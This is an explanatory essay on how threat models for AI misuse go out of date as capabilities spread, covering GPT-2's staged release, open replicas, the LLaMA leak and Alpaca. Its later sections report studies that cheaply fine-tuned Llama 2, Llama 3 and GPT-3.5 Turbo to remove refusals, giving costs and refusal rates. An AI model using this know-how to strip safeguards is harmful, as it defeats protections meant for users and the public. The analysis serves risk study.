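# How threat models in AI safety research go out of date as capabilities spread

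## What a threat model assumes about the attacker, and why the assumption expires

A threat model states who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do, and what the defender is trying to protect. Security engineers wrote threat models long before modern AI, and researchers who study AI misuse adopted the practice. *Security-First AI* (2025) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about an adversary's capabilities, goals and access. A claim that something is safe means very little without those assumptions, since a lock that stops a child with a hairpin may not stop a locksmith with an hour. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the same point about attacks on AI systems, and adds that testing a defence against one fixed attack cannot show that it will hold against somebody who knows how it works and keeps trying.

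A threat model's attacker assumptions describe which models the attacker has and how much money, skill and time. In AI, these assumptions go out of date quickly because models get cheaper, companies publish them for anyone to download, and other people adapt what they download. An ability that three laboratories had one year may be available to thousands of people a few years later. This spread is called diffusion. A threat model is stale if its attacker assumptions were reasonable when it was written but are no longer true.

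### An invented paper and its attacker

Suppose some researchers ask whether criminals could use a language model to write attack code against the software in which small hospitals keep patient records. Only the most capable models of the day can do it, and the companies that own them offer them only as an online service. Every customer has an account, a filter scans requests for signs of misuse, and staff close the accounts of people who ask for attack code. The researchers test these safeguards, find that they catch nearly everyone who tries to misuse the models, and judge them adequate because attackers can reach a capable model only through a monitored service.

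That reads like one assumption. It is really five:

- **Model access.** The attacker can send requests to the model but cannot hold a copy of it.
- **Money.** The attacker can pay for a subscription and cannot pay millions to train a comparable model.
- **Skill.** The attacker can ask for things in plain language and cannot retrain or alter a model.
- **Time.** The attacker has a few days before the company closes the account, so a thousand attempts are out of the question.
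- **Tools.** The attacker has a chat window and copies code out of it by hand.

Few authors fully describe the attacker they assume. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker in the published safety policies of twelve frontier developers. The startup Magic was unusually exact, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker.

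Zhang's remedy is a form that evaluators fill in before testing. It grades the attacker's money in five steps from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from under a day to over six months. Technical skill ranges from typing prompts into someone else's interface, through running a model oneself, to changing its internals. Three more rows cover knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation and infrastructure. The form has no row for model access, which makes sense because Zhang designed it mainly for developers about to publish a model for download, after which everybody has access.

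The parts can also substitute for each other. The evaluation manual of the Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying secure products, rates an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it needs. It warns that these factors are often not independent, since expertise or equipment can replace time, and evaluators should then use the less demanding combination. So the hospital paper's threat model can fail while most of its five parts still hold. According to the manual, weak attackers usually gain little from good equipment, except when someone else builds an attack tool that needs little expertise and gives it away on the internet. AI capabilities spread largely through repeated releases of this kind.

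### How each part fails

Assumptions about what an attacker can do with a given budget expire as prices fall. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023). Most attackers will never train a model, so the price that matters to them is the price of using one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares AI agents on attack and defense tasks, finds that success at hacking puzzles rises steadily with the amount spent per puzzle. An attacker whose budget stays at $500 therefore becomes more dangerous every time prices drop.

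The assumption about access fails when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, which is called an open-weight model. The filter and account closures in the hospital paper operate on the company's servers, so they don't affect a downloaded model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer can ship filters with the weights, but any user can trivially switch them off. The developer also can't take the model back. When OpenAI found in 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively, it restored the earlier version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using copies they already have.

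Some oversight may survive. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, accepts that running a model locally limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. But it observes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal measures such as takedown requests more useful. Such measures are a much weaker defence than the one the hypothetical researchers tested.

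The assumption that an attacker lacks skill fails mostly because other people do the skilled work. A base model, which is a language model that has had only its first large training run, continues whatever text it gets. To get something useful from it, the user has to write an opening that the desired text would naturally follow, and this takes practice. Later training, called post-training, includes fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples, which can make the model follow instructions. A chat fine-tune is a base model trained this way to answer plain requests. Once one group has made a chat fine-tune, anyone who uses it can get useful text without learning to write those openings.

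Developers use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can also use further post-training to remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can remove any model's safeguards. Defenders can at best hope to make the removal laborious. Altering weights takes an expert on Zhang's scale, but downloading a model that someone else has altered does not.

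Attackers can add abilities to a model as well as remove its refusals. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight coding model, eight hours on a single high-end AI chip and no outside help. By retraining the model on its own successes, giving it more attempts, or changing the software around it, the attacker could raise its success rate on a set of hacking puzzles to more than 40 percent above its starting level.

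The last route is that surrounding software, the harness, which gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, and controls how much of the earlier work it reads at each step. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave one open-weight model 169 programming tasks and a tight limit on how much text it could read at once. The model solved 43 tasks with a plain harness and 72 with one that trimmed old output and interrupted the model when it got stuck in a loop. A harness makes two parts of the hospital paper's threat model out of date, because the attacker no longer copies code by hand and the model can keep trying all night.

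That one result does not settle how much harnesses help. When Lewis gave the model a far larger reading window, the gap almost closed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no harness that led consistently, and an advantage measured on one model did not carry over to another. According to *Beyond the Model* (2026), elaborate harnesses help weaker models most, and the gain generally shrinks as models improve. These results come from programming, and misuse may differ. But if this pattern holds, the benefit goes disproportionately to people limited to weaker models, as most attackers are. A claim like "the models available to attackers fail this test" would then also depend on an unstated assumption about the harness. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, calls a model's score meaningless unless its harness is specified.

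### Stale, mistaken or too pessimistic

A threat model that fails today was wrong from the start if a well-informed reader could have shown the flaw at the time of publication. Otherwise, it was fine then and has since gone out of date.

Suppose no downloadable model could write the hospital attack when the hypothetical paper appeared, but one could eighteen months later. The paper's measurements of the monitored service would still be correct, but its threat model would be out of date, because an attacker could use the downloadable model instead.

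If a downloadable model could already do the task when the paper was written, and the researchers missed this because they gave it only one attempt in a chat window, then the paper was wrong from the start rather than outdated by the spread of capabilities. Wei and colleagues make roughly this complaint about most audits of hacking risk, which they say leave out changes that attackers could already make at the time of the audit. Avoiding this kind of mistake takes better testing, while catching a threat model that has gone out of date takes rechecking it on a schedule.

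Authors can also overestimate the attacker by assuming things that no real attacker has, such as the hospital software's private source code and unlimited attempts without detection. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of attacks that copy a model by querying it, notes that every branch of machine-learning security has drawn criticism for settings too far from practice. Excess pessimism leads defenders to spend money on the wrong attacker. But because attackers mostly gain more as capabilities spread, a threat model that was too pessimistic one year can become accurate a few years later without being revised.

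It can be hard to tell a stale assumption from a mistaken one. If a company had already announced that it would release a capable model's weights the following month, authors who relied on the monitored service and didn't mention the announcement were not exactly wrong at the time, but they weren't careful either. How much foresight to expect of authors is a judgement that depends on how predictable the spread of capabilities is.

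### Why the leader stays ahead while old dangers become common

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of that. A developer spends an investment *i* on computing. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *h*(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance, so that

*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)).

Performance here is a direct measurement, such as how well a model predicts text. A capability is something the model can do in the world once its performance is high enough. Compute efficiency combines how many operations a dollar buys with how much performance each operation produces, and both increase over time.

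An improvement lowers the investment needed to reach a given level of performance (the access effect). It also raises the performance that a given investment can achieve (the performance effect).

Some invented numbers show how the two work together. Suppose a model's performance in points is 10 × log₁₀(budget in dollars × efficiency), where efficiency starts at 1 and grows tenfold every two years. Capability X, writing the hospital attack, needs 90 points. The leader spends $100 million on a model, a mid-sized company $1 million, and an individual $10,000.

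| Year | Cost of reaching X | Leader's points | Company's points | Individual's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | $100 million | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | $10 million | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| 6 | $1 million | 110 | 90 | 70 |
| 8 | $100,000 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| 10 | $10,000 | 130 | 110 | 90 |

The second column shows the access effect, and the other three show the performance effect. The leader reaches X in year 2, the company in year 6 and the individual in year 10. The leader stays 40 points ahead of the individual throughout, because each gain in efficiency lifts everybody equally. So by year 10 anyone with $10,000 can do what only the leading laboratory could do before, even though the laboratory's lead hasn't shrunk. People sometimes cite that lead as reassurance about wider access, but it doesn't stop access from spreading.

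The leader also keeps reaching new dangerous capabilities. If a worse capability Y, finding flaws that nobody knew about, requires 110 points, the leader reaches it in year 6, just as the company reaches X. Heim and Pilz describe this staggered pattern in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, and call the wait between the leader's discovery and its spread to many others a "critical period". This is the defenders' preparation window, the time they have before attackers get the capability without safeguards.

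The table rests on three assumptions that Pilz and colleagues later relax: that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone shares in efficiency gains, and that people can use only models they trained themselves. Relaxing the first two mostly helps the leader. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with the increase concentrated among the largest, and leading laboratories increasingly keep their methods secret. For attackers, the third assumption is the important one. If the leader publishes the weights of its year-2 model, the individual has X in year 2, eight years early, for the price of running it, which leaves no time to prepare.

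How long an attacker assumption stays true depends partly on whether it is worded as an absolute capability or as a gap. "Nobody with $10,000 can train a model that does X" refers to an absolute capability. It is true until year 10 and false from then on, and someone who knew the trend could have included that date with the assumption. "The defender's model is 40 points better than the attacker's" refers to a gap, and it is as true in year 10 as in year 0. Particular events can still make it false, even though the passage of time alone doesn't.

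A release of weights is one such event. Another is reaching a ceiling, past which better performance stops being useful. If points above 100 add nothing to the defence of hospital software, the leader's useful lead over the individual falls to 10 points by year 10 and to zero by year 12. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a rich defender could still win at the ceiling by running many more copies of its model, but *Beyond Success Rate* gives some reason for doubt. In its tests, the strongest models came close to their best defensive results within about 20 tool calls, while attackers kept gaining as they spent more.

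The leader's advantage also has to reach the systems that attackers target. A small hospital with old software and no AI gets no protection from the leader's 130 points unless somebody first uses the leader's model to find and fix the hospital's flaws. For some harms, the gap hardly helps. Pilz and colleagues give the example of protein prediction, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. In such cases the risk depends on the attacker's absolute capability, and a threat model that relies on the defender's lead will look current long after that lead has stopped protecting anyone.

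## 2019 to 2022: GPT-2, GPT-3 and the belief that misuse needed skilled operators

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but, worried about misuse, withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It released only a smaller version with 124 million parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. The full model had 1.5 billion and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue coherently for a page or more, though a good result usually took a few tries. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of abusive posts, spam and phishing emails. Some AI researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity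 stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

### The staged release as a bet on diffusion

OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-2 announcement that some researchers could already reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped that delaying release would mean fewer organisations did so at first, and would give people time to discuss the implications of such models. By May it planned to publish progressively larger versions, checking for misuse and for copies by other groups before each release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, gives the timetable.

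| 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI knew about copies |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could train a model as good as this version |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Two students had published a model like the full one |

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced a copy of the full GPT-2 model in June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on it. Google donated the expensive part, about a week on a large cluster of its AI chips, through a research programme that required no formal qualifications. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to, but he dropped the plan on 13 June after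 talking to other researchers.

Publishing the copy would probably have changed little, because it performed poorly. On WikiText2, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, the copy scored 43.79 and GPT-2 scored 18.67, where lower is better. On LAMBADA, another test, the scores were 109.47 and 8.63. In an *Addendum* to the announcement, Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the published method as closely as possible, but unpublished details made a large difference.

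Two months later that knowledge mattered much less. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, trained a model that predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most test datasets, and they published the weights. As Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2*, they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover's developers had held back their largest versions, but their code supplied most of what the students needed. Google donated the computing, which was worth about $50,000. The students also had to rebuild OpenAI's training data. Their version of the dataset became a standard resource and was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate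 students* (2023).

Gokaslan and colleagues presented their model as refuting OpenAI's strategy, which they thought relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI had predicted copies from the start. But it was wrong about who would make them. It had written of organisations with the technical capacity, whereas the first public copy of the full model came from two students who borrowed most of the capacity they needed. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies the episode as model theft, which seems harsh for training one's own model from a published description. But it reasonably concludes that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same thing before defenders were ready.

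The cost of matching GPT-2 has since fallen far below $50,000. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who puts OpenAI's original training cost at about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy trained a model for about $73 that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019. The Next Web covered the release under the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Some of OpenAI's findings were reasons not to publish. A partner institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95 percent of the model's text, but OpenAI had written in August that a usable system would probably need at least 99.9 percent.

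Other findings, however, favored releasing the full model. In a survey, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version that was already public. The small difference suggested that release would add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing tools and models already allow. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it accepted that motivated people could copy the model whatever OpenAI did.

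It is unclear how much the nine-month delay helped. Researchers got time to study detection, but nobody has shown that the delay prevented a particular harm. Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI, came to think that the delay partly backfired. He suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because some of those who copied it wanted to prove the company wrong (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 375*). The Brown students gave much the same reason in their title. The explanation fits Nvidia less well, since it trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters that summer, presumably for other reasons.

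A staged release also works only while the withheld weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### The attackers in the GPT-3 paper

While deciding on GPT-2's release, OpenAI watched for attackers. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier had little skill and few resources, and some were just curious. The middle tier could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier consisted of "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for governments. On public forums, OpenAI found people who talked about misusing GPT-2 but showed little understanding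 of the technology. Most of the talk seemed to follow press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May 2019.

In May 2020 OpenAI's researchers applied the same scheme to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Their analysis of threat actors takes up only a few paragraphs of the paper that introduced the model and contains two judgements based on different evidence.

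To assess the threat from attackers of low and moderate skill, the researchers monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation, malware and computer fraud. They found plenty of talk about misuse after GPT-2 came out, but fewer experiments and no successful deployments since. They concluded that the threat from these people was not immediate, "but significant improvements in reliability could change this."

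Government-backed groups don't plan operations on open forums, so the researchers asked professional threat analysts about them. Nobody had noticed any change in such groups' operations since GPT-2's release. The analysts thought language models might not be worth much investment yet, because no one had convincingly shown that they were better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling their output were at a very early stage.

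To show why reliability matters, the researchers imagine a disinformation bot that writes sensible posts 99 percent of the time and nonsense the rest. If the bot writes 10,000 posts a day, about a hundred will be nonsense, but the operator doesn't know which hundred, so a person has to read all 10,000. At ten seconds each, that is almost 28 hours of reading for every day of posting. The bot has replaced the writers, but the operator now needs several proofreaders. If only one post in 10,000 were nonsense, most operators would stop checking.

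The argument is stronger for some kinds of misuse than for others. An influence operation that passes off invented people as real can lose an account because of one absurd post. A spammer expects nearly every message to fail anyway, so they might send the bad ones along with the rest.

This attacker assumption was good, and more specific than several in the safety policies that Zhang collected six years later. The GPT-3 paper stated what low-skilled attackers could not yet do, gave the evidence, and named the development that would overturn the judgement. That development was an early approximation of a review trigger, an event named in advance that obliges a threat model's authors to revise it.

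It also had weaknesses. The evidence was about GPT-2 and its contemporaries, because attackers had not yet had a chance to use GPT-3. It gave no test or number for "significant improvements in reliability", so careful readers could disagree about whether they had happened, and nobody committed to checking. The condition covered only the model's quality and left out who could get the model and how hard it was to operate.

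In a 2019 OpenAI report, Solaiman and colleagues expected the skill needed to use language models to fall. They warned that someone might build a simple public service for generating text at scale, and compared it to the DeepFakes app and to LOIC, a program that lets people with no particular skill flood a website with traffic. They called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict.

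Simple interfaces already existed in 2019, when a developer named Adam King put the released versions of GPT-2 on a website called Talk to Transformer, where anyone could type an opening and read the continuation. OpenAI's monitoring found no wave of misuse afterwards. A model that rambles is of limited use to a criminal even with an easy interface, so unskilled misuse seems to have required both a simple interface and a reliable model.

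### How the obstacles fell

Lack of access was the first obstacle to misuse that disappeared, although the GPT-3 paper had not listed it. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold use of the model through an online service (InfoQ, 2021). In July 2020 a group of volunteers called EleutherAI set out to build a public replica. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning, who organised everything on a public chat server. Leahy, who had held back the GPT-2 copy a year earlier, was a co-founder.

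EleutherAI defended the project by arguing that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could get such a model by scaling up a known design. The group reasoned that if volunteers with donated computing could do it, keeping the technology from serious attackers was futile, and withholding weights mainly hurt safety researchers. It wrote that it would still not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

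The replicas came out in this order:

- **March 2021:** GPT-Neo, from EleutherAI, with up to 2.7 billion parameters.
- **June 2021:** GPT-J, also from EleutherAI, with 6 billion. It performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size, and could do better at writing code.
- **Early 2022:** GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's largest, with 20 billion. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, trained it on 96 high-end chips.
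- **May 2022:** OPT, from Meta, which the company trained to roughly match GPT-3. According to *OPT* (2022), anyone could download versions of up to 66 billion parameters, and researchers could request the one with 175 billion.

BLOOM, developed by a consortium that included the company Hugging Face, also appeared in 2022 (*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, 2023).

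EleutherAI cited OpenAI's estimate that its own lead over replications was six months at most. That was about right for GPT-2, since the Brown model appeared six months after the announcement. For GPT-3, attackers who could not train a model had to wait much longer than those who could. Several large companies had trained models of that class by mid-2021, but Meta did not share one of GPT-3's size until two years after GPT-3 appeared, and then only with researchers who asked.

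Public weights removed OpenAI's oversight and let skilled users gain some control over the model's output through fine-tuning, but they didn't make the model more reliable or easier to use. As the encyclopedia article *GPT-J* notes, the original model only predicted text. Someone who asked it for a phishing email might get the email, a list of similar requests, or a forum thread complaining about phishing.

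Instruction training removed most of that difficulty. In early 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a set of models based on GPT-3. The company paid people to write good answers to sample requests and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. It then had people rank the model's answers, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used the predictions as a reward for further training. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Instruction training brought the improvement in control that the threat analysts had found missing in 2020, and much of the improvement in reliability. A user could now state the topic, tone and length of a text and usually get something close.

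OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It put a model of this kind on a free web page, where users could ask for something in ordinary language and then ask for changes. They didn't need to program or learn how to phrase an opening. Solaiman and colleagues had worried about a simple public service like this three years earlier, and the model was now good enough to make one useful.

The GPT-3 paper's condition was arguably met by either InstructGPT or ChatGPT, so the assumption lasted somewhere between 20 and 30 months. The problem described in the paper was output too erratic to use without a human filter, and by the end of 2022 that problem had mostly gone for short persuasive texts, which hardly need to be true. A stricter reader could say that the assumption still partly held then, because ChatGPT stated falsehoods with complete confidence.

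In December 2022, both of the easy-to-use models ran on OpenAI's servers, under the company's safeguards, and the downloadable ones were still awkward to use. An attacker who wanted both convenience and privacy had some trouble getting them. That changed in March 2023, when the software company Databricks turned GPT-J into an instruction-following model called Dolly.

### How much misuse followed

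In 2024, Clark looked back at OpenAI's list of feared uses and found that every one of them had happened, though later than expected and with far better models than GPT-2. They had so far done less damage than the team had feared. The most disruptive use Clark could point to, people flooding the internet with low-grade text to make money, was one OpenAI had not listed. Threat models easily miss people who want advertising revenue and are not attacking anyone.

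OpenAI's reports on its own users gave a similar picture of influence operations. In May 2024 the company said it had closed the accounts of five covert campaigns, which it traced to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli firm. They had used its models to write and translate comments and articles, invent biographies for fake accounts and debug code. None seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. Some operators had posted the model's refusal messages, which suggests that the output still needed the human filtering described in the GPT-3 paper and that some operators were not doing it.

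One likely reason for the modest results is that convincing text was never scarce. In a study that OpenAI reported in August 2019, 72 percent of one group of readers judged hand-picked GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. Anyone willing to pick through the output could therefore get passable propaganda. Getting people to read it is harder. Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that platforms catch fake accounts largely by signs other than the text, such as shared internet addresses, the timing of posts and who follows whom, which better prose doesn't change. EleutherAI added that troll farms were already cheap, so replacing their human writers would save little.

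Clark's explanation is that the team had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology, but very few groups in the world resemble OpenAI. Misuse at scale did not happen until there were tools that ordinary people could operate. The team had therefore overestimated most attackers' skill in 2019. OpenAI had corrected this by 2020, but the correction was out of date within about two and a half years.

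The evidence of limited harm is incomplete, as OpenAI partly admitted. Watching forums reveals little about skilled groups that keep their plans private, and Solaiman and colleagues already knew in 2019 that several governments had experimented with language models. A company that bans accounts can count only the misuse on its own service, so OpenAI's figures would not include somebody who rented a server in 2022 and used GPT-J to write spam.

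## 2023 and 2024: downloadable weights and cheap chat fine-tunes

While the convenient models ran only on their developers' servers, researchers could assume that an attacker would face the developer's safeguards. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes two main ones: screening requests and answers, and training the model to refuse. When a developer publishes the weights, only the trained refusals remain, because they are part of the weights.

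### The Llama leak and a chat model for $600

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four base models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. Within days someone put the full model on a file-sharing network, and a link to it spread from the message board 4chan. LLaMA matched or beat much larger models such as GPT-3 in tests, which made it the most powerful language model the public could download, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told the outlet that Meta had ended up in the worst possible position, because the general public still had no easy access to the model but every malicious actor who looked for it could find it.

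CyberScoop wrote that people could already use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, but that fine-tuning it for other harmful tasks would take "a fair amount of technical skill." That was a sensible assumption about attackers in early March 2023, but it was much less useful two weeks later, because skilled people had started fine-tuning the model and giving away the results.

On 13 March a Stanford group published Alpaca, a chat fine-tune of the smallest LLaMA (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). The group started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 more with text-davinci-003, one of its instruction-following models. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight rented chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the students preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89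 times. A spin-off soon ran on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

To limit misuse, the Stanford group put a content filter on its public demonstration, then took the demonstration down, partly because the filter was inadequate. It accepted that publishing the recipe would help some bad actors, but judged that the benefit to research was greater. It also argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add very little risk. This is probably true, but the group itself published the recipe on the same day it made this argument.

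In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They asked whether Meta had assessed the risk of LLaMA reaching people it had not approved, and considered offering access through a hosted service instead. They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. But LLaMA was a base model that Meta had never trained to refuse anything, and Meta added refusals in its next release.

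### Llama 2 and the price of removing its refusals

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 for anyone to download and, with some restrictions, use commercially. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) noted that earlier downloadable models had matched GPT-3 but could not replace products like ChatGPT, whose makers had fine-tuned them heavily. Meta therefore included chat versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The largest base model scored 68.9 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 70.0 for GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4, and was much further behind at writing code.

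Meta took the refusals seriously and, according to Gade and colleagues, hired more than 350 people for one part of the safety training. Human raters tried about 2,000 hostile prompts and found fewer violations in Llama 2's chat versions than in several other open models and ChatGPT. Meta also held back a version with 34 billion parameters because it had not had enough time to test it.

All this testing assumed an attacker who types prompts. According to *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), Meta's paper does not discuss an attacker who fine-tunes the model to stop refusing. Meta's paper came out four months after Alpaca showed how cheaply fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, so the omission looks more like a mistake than an assumption that went out of date.

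That autumn three groups measured how much such an attacker would have to pay. All three tested Llama 2, and *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its own service. *Badllama 3* (2024) repeated the measurement on Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models.

| Study | Model | Cost | Outcome |
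|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | under $0.20 | complied with nearly any harmful request |
| Gade and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 13 billion | under $200 | refusals fell from 99% to 2% |
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | under $200 | refusals fell from 95% to under 1% |
| *Badllama 3*, 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | under $0.50 | safety training removed |
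| *Badllama 3*, 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | under $2.50 | safety training removed |

For comparison, Gade and colleagues estimate that the computing for the first training run of the 13-billion-parameter model cost about $553,000. An attacker gets the benefit of that training for less than a two-thousandth of the price, with almost no loss of quality. The altered 70-billion-parameter model even scored slightly higher on MMLU than the original.

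The drop from $200 to $2.50 in less than a year slightly overstates the trend, because Lermen and colleagues included the cost of producing training examples, while the 2024 figure covers only computing. Still, according to *Badllama 3*, the computing time needed fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

Most attackers never had to pay even the small cost of fine-tuning. Gade and colleagues kept their altered model private, but other people had already published an "uncensored" version of the same Llama 2 model, which refused only 13 percent of the harmful requests in one test. By 2024, the changes made by fine-tuning could also fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people could add to their own copies of the model.

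Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. A company adapting a model for customer service could therefore damage its safeguards without noticing.

Closed models may still be safer, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo failed too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that removing safeguards is far cheaper when weights are public, but the table gives little support for this, since the cheapest removal was on OpenAI's own service. The stronger argument is that a closed model's developer can still act. OpenAI can inspect the data that customers upload, reject it, close the account and withdraw the altered model. Qi and colleagues warned OpenAI before they published, but a warning to Meta would not have changed the copies of Llama 2 that people already had.

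These studies mainly measured whether a model would attempt a harmful task, not whether it could do the task well. Gade and colleagues did have a person rate the answers, and found them moderately to very helpful. Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that the models of the day had limited potential for misuse. They also found that a simple prompting trick had already cut Llama 2-Chat's refusals to between 35 and 55 percent, so a persistent user gained less from fine-tuning than the table suggests.

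That reassurance weakens as models improve. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 models of different sizes and found that the larger ones had more dangerous capabilities once their safeguards were gone. With each generation, an attacker can get a more dangerous model for the same few dollars.

### Why cheap imitation copied style better than ability

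Alpaca's near-tie with OpenAI's model persuaded many people that closed models would soon have no advantage. If attackers could copy a leading model for $600, threat models would have to assume that they could copy every new closed model within weeks. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such copying worked and found that the resemblance was mostly superficial.

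"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) tested versions of GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA that had been fine-tuned on various amounts of ChatGPT's output. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT, and rated about 70 percent of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. On one factual test, Natural Questions, the larger LLaMA scored 20 before it was fine-tuned and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31.

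Meanwhile, the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues argue that this happened because a model gets most of its knowledge from its first large training run, and a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge.

This is more reassuring for some attacks than for others. Scam emails mostly need fluent, confident text, which imitation provides. Someone who needs working attack code gets confident errors, which an unskilled attacker would struggle to spot. The imitations also copied some of ChatGPT's refusals, which was a small, unplanned safeguard.

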